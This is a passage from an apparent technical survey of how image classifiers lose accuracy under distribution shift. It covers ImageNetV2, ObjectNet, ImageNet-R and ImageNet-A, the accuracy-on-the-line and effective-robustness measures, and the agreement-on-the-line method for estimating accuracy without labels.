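To test the explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed pictures from both sets to new workers, 40 per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been slightly ahead in the original measurements. Both figures are higher than the original ones, probably because Engstrom's team screened its workers more strictly. The bias also appears in the original data. When the team repeated the matching with only five workers' answers per picture, the accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14.

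They then estimated how accurate each model would be on ImageNetV2 if its pictures had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{adjusted}} = \int P_{V2}(\text{correct} \mid s)\; p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}(s)\, ds$$

Nobody can observe the true frequency s directly, so the adjusted accuracy gap depends on how one estimates s. Treating the frequencies measured from 40 workers as exact reduces the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. The jackknife, a standard correction for bias in small samples, reduces it to 4.6. Modeling the distribution of the true frequencies with smooth curves reduces it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

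People usually quote the last figure, which depends most on modeling choices. But even the crudest method explains half of the drop, and Engstrom and colleagues mention further sources of noise that they did not model, such as some workers selecting pictures more readily than others. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* still described the drop as unexplained in 2024, but that description no longer fits most of it.

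### How people do on ImageNetV2

The bias explains why ImageNetV2 has more atypical pictures than intended, but it doesn't settle whether a good classifier should do worse on them. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared 72 models with five of its own authors.

Three of the five first reviewed 182,597 different predictions that the models had made on 40,683 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and accepted every label that fit its image. A classifier's multi-label accuracy is the share of images to which it gives an accepted label. About 18% of the ImageNet validation images had more than one accepted label. An independent relabeling, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), found no acceptable label for 3,163 of the 50,000 validation images.

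The five people then trained for about two months on other ImageNet images. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and asked an experienced dog-show judge about breeds. For the test, they labeled 1,000 images from each set, shuffled together. They could look at the guide and 100 training images per class, and took a median of 26 seconds per image.

| | Multi-label accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Multi-label accuracy on ImageNetV2 (%) |
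|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp, a stronger network | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes, pretrained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

No person's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point between the two sets, while the models in the study lost between 5 and 8. With 1,000 images per set, the test could have missed a human drop of a point or two, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as ResNet-50's. Persons A, B and C had seen the images when they reviewed the labels, and waited six months to let the memory fade. Persons D and E had not seen them and did about equally well on both sets.

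So the selection bias does not justify the models' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2. Mechanical Turk workers confirm the labels of its pictures less often than those of the original ImageNet pictures, but trained people with enough time label both sets equally accurately. Shankar and colleagues point out that we still don't know how well untrained people would do.

Better labels don't eliminate the accuracy drop either. The models lose fewer percentage points in multi-label accuracy than in top-1 accuracy, but they start from higher scores. On the probit scale, the three networks in the table lose 0.31, 0.33 and 0.44 in multi-label accuracy, compared with 0.34 for ResNet-152's top-1 drop from 78.3% to 67.0%.

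People and models also fail on different pictures. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of them dogs and the other a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, 19 of which showed objects. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, person C scored 99.1% on ImageNet and 99.8% on ImageNetV2, while FixRes scored 95.0% and 89.1%. Measured human accuracy on ImageNet therefore depends a lot on how well the person knows dog breeds.

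Label quality matters more as models improve, because faulty labels make up a larger share of the remaining errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the remaining mistakes of top models on a multi-label version of ImageNet, where the best models score about 97%. Nearly half of these mistakes were acceptable answers, and human reviewers found another 40% obviously wrong.

### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2 was meant to differ as little as possible from ImageNet. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) set out to avoid a bias in web photos, which tend to show objects in their usual places and poses. A network can learn to rely on these, for example by recognizing a chair partly from the room around it.

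Mechanical Turk workers photographed objects at home, following random instructions that specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. Each worker read a short description of the object, usually without seeing a picture, so that the instructions wouldn't favor a particular kind of chair or teapot. A box on the phone's screen then showed the required pose, and the worker lined the object up with it, usually to within about 20 degrees.

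The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 pictures, and the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, sent by people who did not own the object. The classes include only things people keep at home and can safely move, so there are no animals, cars or beds.

On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, six networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet pictures than on ImageNet pictures. ResNet-152, for example, classified only 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly.

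ObjectNet has no training set, and its license forbids adjusting a model's parameters on its images for any reason. Every image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers must remove before they run a model. The border helps people recognize ObjectNet images that have ended up in a training collection. Researchers had previously found an overlap between ImageNet and a popular collection of bird photographs. According to the terms quoted in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), anyone who posts individual ObjectNet images on the web must leave the border on. But cropping or resizing an image can easily remove the border, so finding no red borders in a training collection is only weak evidence that it contains no ObjectNet images.

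### What causes the drop on ObjectNet?

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random rooms, rotations and camera angles. For each class, they ranked the conditions from best to worst by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the ranked results over all classes. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for angles. They report that choosing only the better conditions brings accuracy most of the way back to its ImageNet level.

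This analysis exaggerates the effect, because ranking the conditions separately for each class creates a gap even if the conditions make no difference. ObjectNet has about 160 pictures per class, or 40 per room. If a network's true accuracy on a class were 30% in every room, chance alone would put the best and worst of the four rooms about 15 points apart on average. The gap would be smaller for very easy or very hard classes. The conditions may well matter, but these figures do not show how much. The overall drop of 40 to 45 points does not depend on this ranking.

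Barbu and colleagues also made a one-time exception to their own rule and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had typically added about 37 points. A few examples are therefore not enough for a network to overcome ObjectNet's difficulty, which fits the idea that the dataset's variety is the obstacle.

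Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that ObjectNet mixes up two tasks. Most ImageNet pictures show a single object, often close up, while ObjectNet pictures often contain several, so a network may be marked wrong for naming another object in the picture. Borji drew a box around the labeled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed part alone.

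Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own results on the full pictures, and 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results, which were better than Borji's. The gain was particularly large for bananas, from 27% to 70%. Even adding 30 points to the best published results would leave accuracy on ObjectNet at least 15 points below accuracy on ImageNet.

Cropping also makes the task easier, because it locates the object for the network and enlarges it. The ImageNet scores in the comparison come from whole pictures, and cropping might have raised them too. It is also unclear how cluttered ObjectNet is. Barbu and colleagues describe its objects as mostly centered and rarely hidden, with many uncluttered backgrounds. In an earlier version of the reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji acknowledged not having measured the clutter.

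While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels on objects including a pillow, a skirt and a tray. Hands covered some objects, and a container of pet food was recognizable only from the writing on it. Some classes are hard to tell apart, such as "bath towel" and "dishrag or hand towel". Borji gives examples of these problems without counting them, so they don't show how much of the drop bad labels cause. Taori and colleagues accept that there may be label problems but note that a substantial drop remains after Borji's reanalysis.

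### Is ObjectNet hard for people?

Barbu and colleagues reported human accuracy of about 95%, but only from a pilot with seven people, who had to say which objects were present in a scene. That is easier than giving the one label that the test counts as correct.

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, to measure how long people need to see a picture to recognize it. They took 2,500 pictures each from ImageNet and ObjectNet, all from the same 50 household classes, and cropped them to the object. Each picture appeared on screen for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted visual processing. The viewer then picked one of the 50 class names. After discarding some faulty pictures, the team had 200,382 answers for 4,771 pictures. A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest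 exposure at which most viewers named it correctly.

The two datasets were about equally hard for people. Nearly 90% of the pictures in each were easy, and very few were hard. In a smaller laboratory test with 12 people and 200 pictures from both sets, viewers who had the full 10 seconds were almost always right.

The experiment doesn't show whether clutter makes ObjectNet harder for people, because the pictures were cropped. But it is relevant to the gap of at least 15 points that Borji expected to remain after cropping. People recognize the cropped objects about as easily in either dataset, so unusual objects and poses are probably a real weakness of the networks tested. The 50 classes were also chosen to be unlike one another, so viewers did not have to distinguish between similar classes such as the towels.

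### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues collected the kinds of images ImageNet had left out, mainly by searching Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". They chose classes partly by how many renditions exist, since renditions of strawberries are easier to find than renditions of radiators.

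Mechanical Turk workers first picked out the true examples from the results, using a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface. Graduate students then checked each remaining picture and kept it only if the label was correct and no other label applied. Because of the second condition, ImageNet-R avoids ImageNet's problem of images that fit more than one label.

Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain why ResNet-50's error is 63.9% on these renditions but 7.9% on photographs of the same classes. People can probably classify the renditions accurately, because the students had to recognize each picture to approve it, although they knew which class to look for. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite evidence that people recognize scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

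The meaning of the error is more debatable. Renditions keep an object's general shape but change its texture, and ImageNet-trained networks rely heavily on texture. A network that fails on an embroidered strawberry has learned something narrower than what people mean by "strawberry", but nobody trained it on embroidery. Instagram does contain renditions, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, so ImageNet-R is a weaker test of how well networks trained on Instagram pictures handle unfamiliar images.

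ImageNet-Sketch is a narrower set, made up of line drawings. Because it changes the style in just one way, a drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than on ImageNet-R, which mixes sculptures, tattoos and video-game images. Its quality control seems to have been weaker, though. When Hendrycks and colleagues added its drawings to ImageNet-R, they left out mirror-image duplicates, completely black pictures and the whole "pirate ship" class, which contained the wrong images. Classifiers can't identify an object in a black picture, and duplicates make the set look larger than it is. These faults affect every model, so they matter less for comparing models than for judging how far each one is from perfect accuracy.

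### ImageNet-A

For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and other researchers downloaded labeled pictures from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources, then kept only those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues call this method adversarial filtering. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes the selected pictures as "natural adversarial examples", although nobody altered them.

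The method makes the size of the drop hard to interpret, because the ResNet-50 used for filtering gets every picture wrong by construction, regardless of its general accuracy. When Taori and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their ordinary accuracy, the trend had a sharp bend, or "knee", at ResNet-50. Models with lower ordinary accuracy scored close to 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing among 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

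An invented example shows why the line turns up so steeply. Suppose ResNet-50 correctly classifies 60 of 100 candidate pictures, and the other 40 become the test. A newer network correctly classifies 58 of the first 60 and 6 of the other 40. Its accuracy is 4 points higher than ResNet-50's on all 100 pictures (64% against 60%) but 15 points higher on the filtered test (15% against 0%), because the filter removed every picture that ResNet-50 got right, including the two that the newer network got wrong. Weaker networks score near 0% on the filtered test because they fail on almost all the pictures that ResNet-50 fails on.

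Filtering against one network therefore finds pictures that are hard for that network and similar networks. Some will be hard for any classifier, but others are hard because of quirks that the next design may not share. On test sets not filtered this way, the initial drops in accuracy were smaller, but later models closed the gap more slowly.

Taori and colleagues found the same pattern in a language test called Swag, whose makers had also filtered the questions against existing models. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A large initial drop on a filtered test is therefore weak evidence that the test will stay hard.

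### Video frames and applications

Natural shifts can also be very small. Taori and colleagues include two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. In each, they score a network first on one chosen frame per clip, then on the frame it handles worst within ten frames on either side. People see almost no difference between these frames. Taking the worst of about 20 attempts would lower the score even if errors were random, so the drop measures how consistent a network's answers are more than how well it handles any particular change.

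All of these test sets check whether a classifier trained on one general collection of photographs works on another. In practical applications, the shift often comes from the work itself, as when a conservation project installs a new camera. WILDS, a benchmark collection that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, brings together shifts of this kind, and Borji notes that it covers other types of data as well as images. One of its datasets, iWildCam, tests classifiers on photographs from cameras that were not used for the training data.

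Application data can also let researchers change one thing at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues built a dataset of Google Street View images showing the shopfronts of 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images came from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and were taken with a new type of camera. Each of four test sets differed from the training data in only one way, either the year, the country or the camera. Older images and an older camera made little difference, but error rates roughly doubled on shopfronts in France, whichever training method the team used. French shopfronts have a visibly different style, but the team found no consistent visible sign of the year or the camera. The experiments covered only a few training methods, partly because the researchers could keep each version of the dataset for just 30 days.

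## Does better ordinary accuracy bring better accuracy on shifted data?

Classifiers lose accuracy on nearly all of these test sets, but on many of them, a model's ID accuracy alone closely predicts its OOD accuracy. On the probit scale, the ID and OOD accuracies of many different models lie close to one straight line. Researchers call this pattern accuracy-on-the-line, after the title of Miller and colleagues' paper.

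The pattern first appeared when researchers rebuilt standard test sets. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 new pictures from the same source as CIFAR-10's, followed the original labeling instructions and tested 30 models. All lost accuracy, but the more accurate models lost less. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.62 points on the new one. The best model led a standard ResNet by 4 points on the old pictures and by 8 on the new ones.

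A year later, with more models, Recht and colleagues estimated the slope at 1.69 for CIFAR-10 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and 1.11 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2 (1.07 to 1.19). The order of the models hardly changed between the original and new test sets. On both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, ResNet-152 ranked 21st, AlexNet ranked 64th, and Fisher vectors, a method from before neural networks became standard, ranked 65th.

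Slopes above 1 seem to show that accurate models also cope better with the shift. Whether they do depends on how one measures the loss, as three of the CIFAR-10 models illustrate. (Random features is a simple method that involves no deep network.)

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Loss in points | Error rate multiplied by | Loss on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
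| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 1.9 | 0.45 |

On the probit scale, the accuracy of all three classifiers falls by nearly the same amount, so there is no need to credit the PyramidNet with a special ability to handle new pictures. It looks by far the most robust of the three when the drop is measured in percentage points, but the least robust when measured by the growth of its error rate.

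### Two large studies

Rebuilt test sets are close copies of the originals, so the linear trend might have held only for very mild shifts. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions, which included natural shifts, artificial corruptions and deliberate attacks. They fitted lines only to the 78 "standard" models, which were trained on just the usual ImageNet training set with no special effort at robustness. The r² was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, 0.95 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust.

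They suggest that the fit may be looser on YTBB-Robust because its categories match ImageNet's poorly or because it has only 2,530 images. The category mismatch is the more likely cause, since ImageNet-Vid-Robust has fewer than half as many images and its results still fit a line well.

Miller and colleagues went beyond ImageNet and beyond neural networks. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers and logistic regression, and ran about 100,000 evaluations. These are some of their fits on the probit scale:

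| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, small pictures taken from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
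| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

FMoW-WILDS is the most persuasive case, because the shift comes from a real application. The task is to sort satellite images into 62 kinds of land or building use, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score is also stricter than the ID score, because it counts only the world region, out of five, where the model is least accurate, usually Africa. Even so, the models' ID and OOD scores follow a line nearly as closely as they do on the rebuilt test sets.

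The linear trend is much weaker on iWildCam. For models trained only on iWildCam photographs, the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. Part of the scatter is probably measurement noise, because the iWildCam score gives every species equal weight and many species have ten test photographs or fewer.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no usable line, including some kinds of artificial noise. Even where a line exists, it may not extend to very weak models. When the researchers added simple methods such as random forests to the ImageNet models, these methods fell near the line on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R but fit it less well on ObjectNet.

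Even when R² is high, the line may not predict which of two similar models will do better on shifted data. If the models' OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.996 leaves a typical scatter of about 0.03 around the line, or about one percentage point for a model near 70% accuracy. Competing models often differ by less than that. Among the models Recht and colleagues tested, PNASNet ranked first on ImageNet, 0.4 points ahead of NASNet-A-Large in fourth place, but both scored 72.2% on ImageNetV2.

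A few outliers can also inflate R². In one case in *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, several models with accuracy below 40% produced a high R² even though the predictions ranked the models poorly. *ODP-Bench* therefore uses rank correlation for its main results. Outliers are less of a concern for the tightest fits above, which are based on hundreds of models with a wide range of accuracies.

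### What moves a model along the line

Published models differ in many ways, so a linear trend across them does not prove that raising a given model's ID accuracy will raise its OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this more directly by changing one aspect of training at a time in three kinds of CIFAR-10 model (a linear classifier, random features and a ResNet).

The researchers first varied the models' settings, which for the ResNet were its depth (18 to 101 layers), its learning rate and two other training parameters. In a second test, they trained ResNets for 350 passes through the data and scored them after every pass. In a third, they trained models on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. Each change altered accuracy, often by a lot, but the models stayed on the line already fitted to the full collection, with an R² of 0.99 in all three tests. A half-trained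 ResNet therefore has about the same OOD accuracy as a fully trained but weaker model with the same ID accuracy.

The same tests gave similar results on CINIC-10, artificial fog and FMoW-WILDS. On FMoW-WILDS, R² stayed above 0.99 for average accuracy and above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

Taori and colleagues cut the number of ImageNet training images by factors of 2 to 32. In a second experiment, they cut the number of classes from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125, and scored every model on the same 125 classes. Neither change moved models off the ImageNetV2 line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) uses this kind of result to rule out training set size as the reason CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, lies above the line.

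These experiments only add or remove data from the same source, so they do not show what happens when the extra images come from somewhere else. Taori and colleagues also note that their subsets are all smaller than ImageNet, so they would not have detected a benefit that appears only with much larger collections.

Larger networks gain OOD accuracy mostly because they gain ID accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing shifts, tested this on DeiT3, a family of networks of different sizes. Larger versions had higher OOD accuracy, but after an adjustment for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358, so at equal ID accuracy the larger networks did slightly worse. This result covers only one family, but it is consistent with the older studies' finding that size brings no separate benefit.

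Miller and colleagues conjecture that the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way, by minimizing error on the original training data. The conjecture covers shifts such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (the first rebuilt test set) or ImageNet to ImageNetV2. If it holds, anyone choosing between such models can pick the one with the best ID accuracy, at least when the gap between them is more than a point or so.

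### Predicting accuracy on ImageNetV2

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted the line for ImageNetV2 to 50 networks from a public library:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{V2}) = 0.946\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ImageNet}}) - 0.309$$

A network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet has a predicted accuracy of about 69% on ImageNetV2. The probit of 0.80 is 0.842. Multiplying this by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.487, and a standard normal variable falls below 0.487 with probability 0.687.

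The prediction can be compared with accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured three years earlier. The last column uses their own line in raw percentages, which is 1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2, measured (%) | Probit line (%) | Raw line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
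| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 43.9 | 42.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 18.8 |

The probit line is always accurate to within one percentage point, even for Fisher vectors, which are not a neural network and so cannot have been among the 50 models used for the fit. The raw line predicts the stronger networks well but is off by more than five points for Fisher vectors.

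The classical bounds from domain adaptation research on the gap between ID and OOD accuracy are not this precise. AlexNet's loss of 12.5 points means that the distance d between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 must be at least about 0.125. Even if d is only 0.125, the bound allows a network with 80% ID accuracy to score anywhere from 67.5% to 92.5% on ImageNetV2.

Miller and colleagues point out a more basic limitation of the bounds, which can make OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it to be nearly equal to ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the two differ substantially, yet ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy. However, a bound covers every possible classifier, while the line describes only the kinds of model that researchers have tested. The bounds do not explain why those models line up, which is a question for theory.

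### Effective and relative robustness

If better ID accuracy usually brings better OOD accuracy, a new training method can improve OOD accuracy without specifically addressing the shift. Taori and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models. Model A falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, while model B falls from 90% to 76%. B's OOD accuracy is one point higher, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points and A's by only 5.

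Comparing models by their OOD accuracy, or by the drop from ID to OOD accuracy, ignores the OOD accuracy one would expect given each model's ID accuracy. OOD accuracy favors models that are better at the task in general. The drop can also mislead. AlexNet loses 12.5 points on ImageNetV2 and PNASNet loses only 10.7, though both lie on the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy.

Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline β(x), the OOD accuracy that the line for standard models predicts at ID accuracy x. The difference is the model's effective robustness:

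$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_D(f))$$

A model on the line has an effective robustness of 0, and a model above it has a positive score. If the ImageNetV2 line served as the baseline for models A and B, it would predict accuracies on the shifted data of 68.7% for A and 81.7% for B. A's effective robustness would be about +6 points and B's about −6, so A would count as much more robust. B would still be the better choice for someone who only wants the most correct answers on the shifted data.

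Making a model worse can also give it high effective robustness. Miller and colleagues describe a classifier that sometimes returns a random label regardless of the image. Suppose a network scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.7% on ImageNetV2, which puts it exactly on the line. If we replace half of its answers with random labels, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 34%. The line predicts only 29% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 40% on ImageNet, so the altered network has an effective robustness of about +5 points.

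To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness. It compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the same model f without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)$$

For the sabotaged network, relative robustness is about −34 points. A useful method should score above zero on both measures.

A milder version of the problem occurs with real training methods. A ResNet-50 trained on zoom-blurred images, listed by Taori and colleagues, has an effective robustness of +1.2 points on ImageNetV2. But its ImageNet accuracy is only 61%, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and its relative robustness, estimated from the probit line, is roughly −14 points.

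### How the baseline affects the score

Effective robustness is a distance from a fitted line, so it depends on which models are used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues leave out models with robustness treatments or extra training data when they fit the line, β. Including those models would move the line toward them and make their effective robustness smaller.

The scale of the axes matters most for models at either end of the accuracy range. Fisher vectors would have an effective robustness of +5 points against the raw line in the table above, but have −1 against the probit line. At 90% ImageNet accuracy, the raw line predicts 79.7% on ImageNetV2 and the probit line predicts 81.7%, a difference of two points. Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of about that size on ImageNetV2, 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, which is one of their main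 outliers among accurate models.

They use the logit scale, on which the baseline is

$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b)$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and w and b are the fitted slope and intercept. The fit takes place on the logit scale, but the final subtraction is in ordinary percentage points. For ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 in raw percentages and 1.0 on either the probit or the logit scale.

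Small effective robustness scores deserve caution on any scale, because sampling error can move a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by up to one percentage point. In Taori and colleagues' results, BN-Inception has an effective robustness of +1.0 with no robustness treatment.

The choice of ID test set can reverse which models look more robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. When the horizontal axis showed ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. When it showed accuracy on held-out YFCC pictures, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

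The reason is that a model usually scores lower on an "ID" test set that does not match its own training data. A lower ID score lowers the OOD accuracy that the line predicts, and the model's actual OOD accuracy then looks impressive. Shi and colleagues propose a baseline that uses both ID accuracies, x and y:

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b)$$

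Predicting OOD accuracy from accuracy on two ID test sets means fitting a plane instead of a line. One test of this method used 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two, with CIFAR-10.2 as the OOD test set. When CIFAR-10 was the only ID test set, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 percentage points. Adding ImageNet as a second ID test set reduced that average to 0.6 points and raised the fit's R² from 0.981 to 0.996.

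The better fit is not strong evidence by itself, because adding a predictor never lowers R² on the models used for the fit. The two ID scores together also partly indicate which data a model was trained on, so fitting a plane to them may hide a real advantage of one training set over another. The method is more convincing as a warning that a single line can mislead. When two models were trained on different data, an effective robustness score means little without the name of the ID test set used to compute it.

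## What is agreement-on-the-line, and how does it give accuracy without labels?

Fitting a line between ID and OOD accuracy takes labels for the shifted pictures, and anyone who has those labels can simply measure OOD accuracy. A conservation project that installs new cameras soon has thousands of new pictures but usually no labels for them. Agreement, the share of pictures to which two models give the same label, can be computed from the pictures alone:

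$$\mathrm{agr}_D(f,g) = P_{x\sim D}\,[f(x)=g(x)]$$

Baek and colleagues found that when neural networks' accuracies follow a line, the agreements between pairs of those networks follow nearly the same line. They call this agreement-on-the-line. A researcher can therefore fit the line to agreements, which don't require OOD labels, and use it to predict OOD accuracy. The finding followed a simpler one about agreement on ID data.

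### Two networks disagree about as often as each one errs

Suppose two networks each mislabel a share ε of the test images. The share on which they disagree can range from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of identically designed classifiers on separate training sets and found that disagreement was close to ε, so agreement was close to accuracy.

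Independent mistakes would not produce this result. If two classifiers were each right half the time on a ten-class problem, and their mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would agree on about 28% of the pictures, not 50%.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, showed that the networks don't need separate training sets. Two training runs on the same pictures are enough, with only the random seed changed, which sets the network's starting weights or the order of the pictures. They call the pattern the generalization disagreement equality:

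$$\mathbb{E}_{f,g}\,[1-\mathrm{agr}_D(f,g)] = \mathbb{E}_f\,[1-\mathrm{acc}_D(f)]$$

The averages are over training runs. In one experiment, they trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with these results over 100 networks per row:

| What differs between the runs | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Training pictures only | 34.1 | 35.4 |
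| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Order of the pictures only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

In the last two rows, disagreement is only about three points below error, which is surprising because networks trained on the same pictures would be expected to make mostly the same mistakes. Disagreement also tracked error across ResNets with different widths, depths and other settings, with an R² generally above 0.85. Part of that fit came from mixing networks trained with and without data augmentation. Within either group, R² was around 0.7.

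### The calibration condition

Nakkiran and Bansal had already found that the equality between error and disagreement does not hold picture by picture. On many pictures the runs disagree more often than they are wrong, on many others they are wrong more often than they disagree, and the two kinds of picture roughly cancel out. This rules out the simple explanation that every picture is either so easy that all runs get it right or so hard that all runs guess at random, because error and disagreement would then match on each picture.

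Jiang and colleagues proved that calibration is enough to make them cancel. If we train the same network many times to tell cats from dogs, some share q of the runs will label a given picture "cat". This collection of runs, called an ensemble, is calibrated if a share q of the pictures with that value show cats.

On pictures with q = 0.8, two randomly chosen runs disagree when one answers "cat" and the other "dog", which has probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Of these pictures, 80% show cats, which 20% of the runs get wrong, and 20% show dogs, which 80% of the runs get wrong, so the error is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. For any q, the disagreement and the error both equal 2q(1 − q), so they also match over the whole test set.

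The full proof covers any number of classes and needs calibration only on average over the classes. If an ensemble is slightly miscalibrated, the gap between disagreement and error is at most the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE), which adds up the mismatches between q and the true share over all values of q. In the experiment above, the CACE was 0.044 and the gap was 0.012 when both the pictures and the starting weights differed. When only the order differed, the CACE was 0.101 and the gap was 0.033. The bound is loose, but the better-calibrated ensembles had smaller gaps.

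The theorem concerns averages over many runs, so it doesn't explain why a single pair of networks usually comes close to the equality, even though an ensemble of two is badly calibrated.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, made the more practical objection that checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels for that data, so without labels nobody can use the theorem to decide when to trust the estimate. Jiang and colleagues accept this in their final version, but add that calibration seems safe to assume on ID data. Kirsch and Gal also found that, even on ID data, ensembles are less well calibrated where their members disagree more, which is when someone would want a reliable estimate of the error. They also consider the theorem less deep than it looks, because the expected disagreement is the error implied by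 the ensemble's own confidence, and this strong form of calibration makes that equal to the real error almost by definition.

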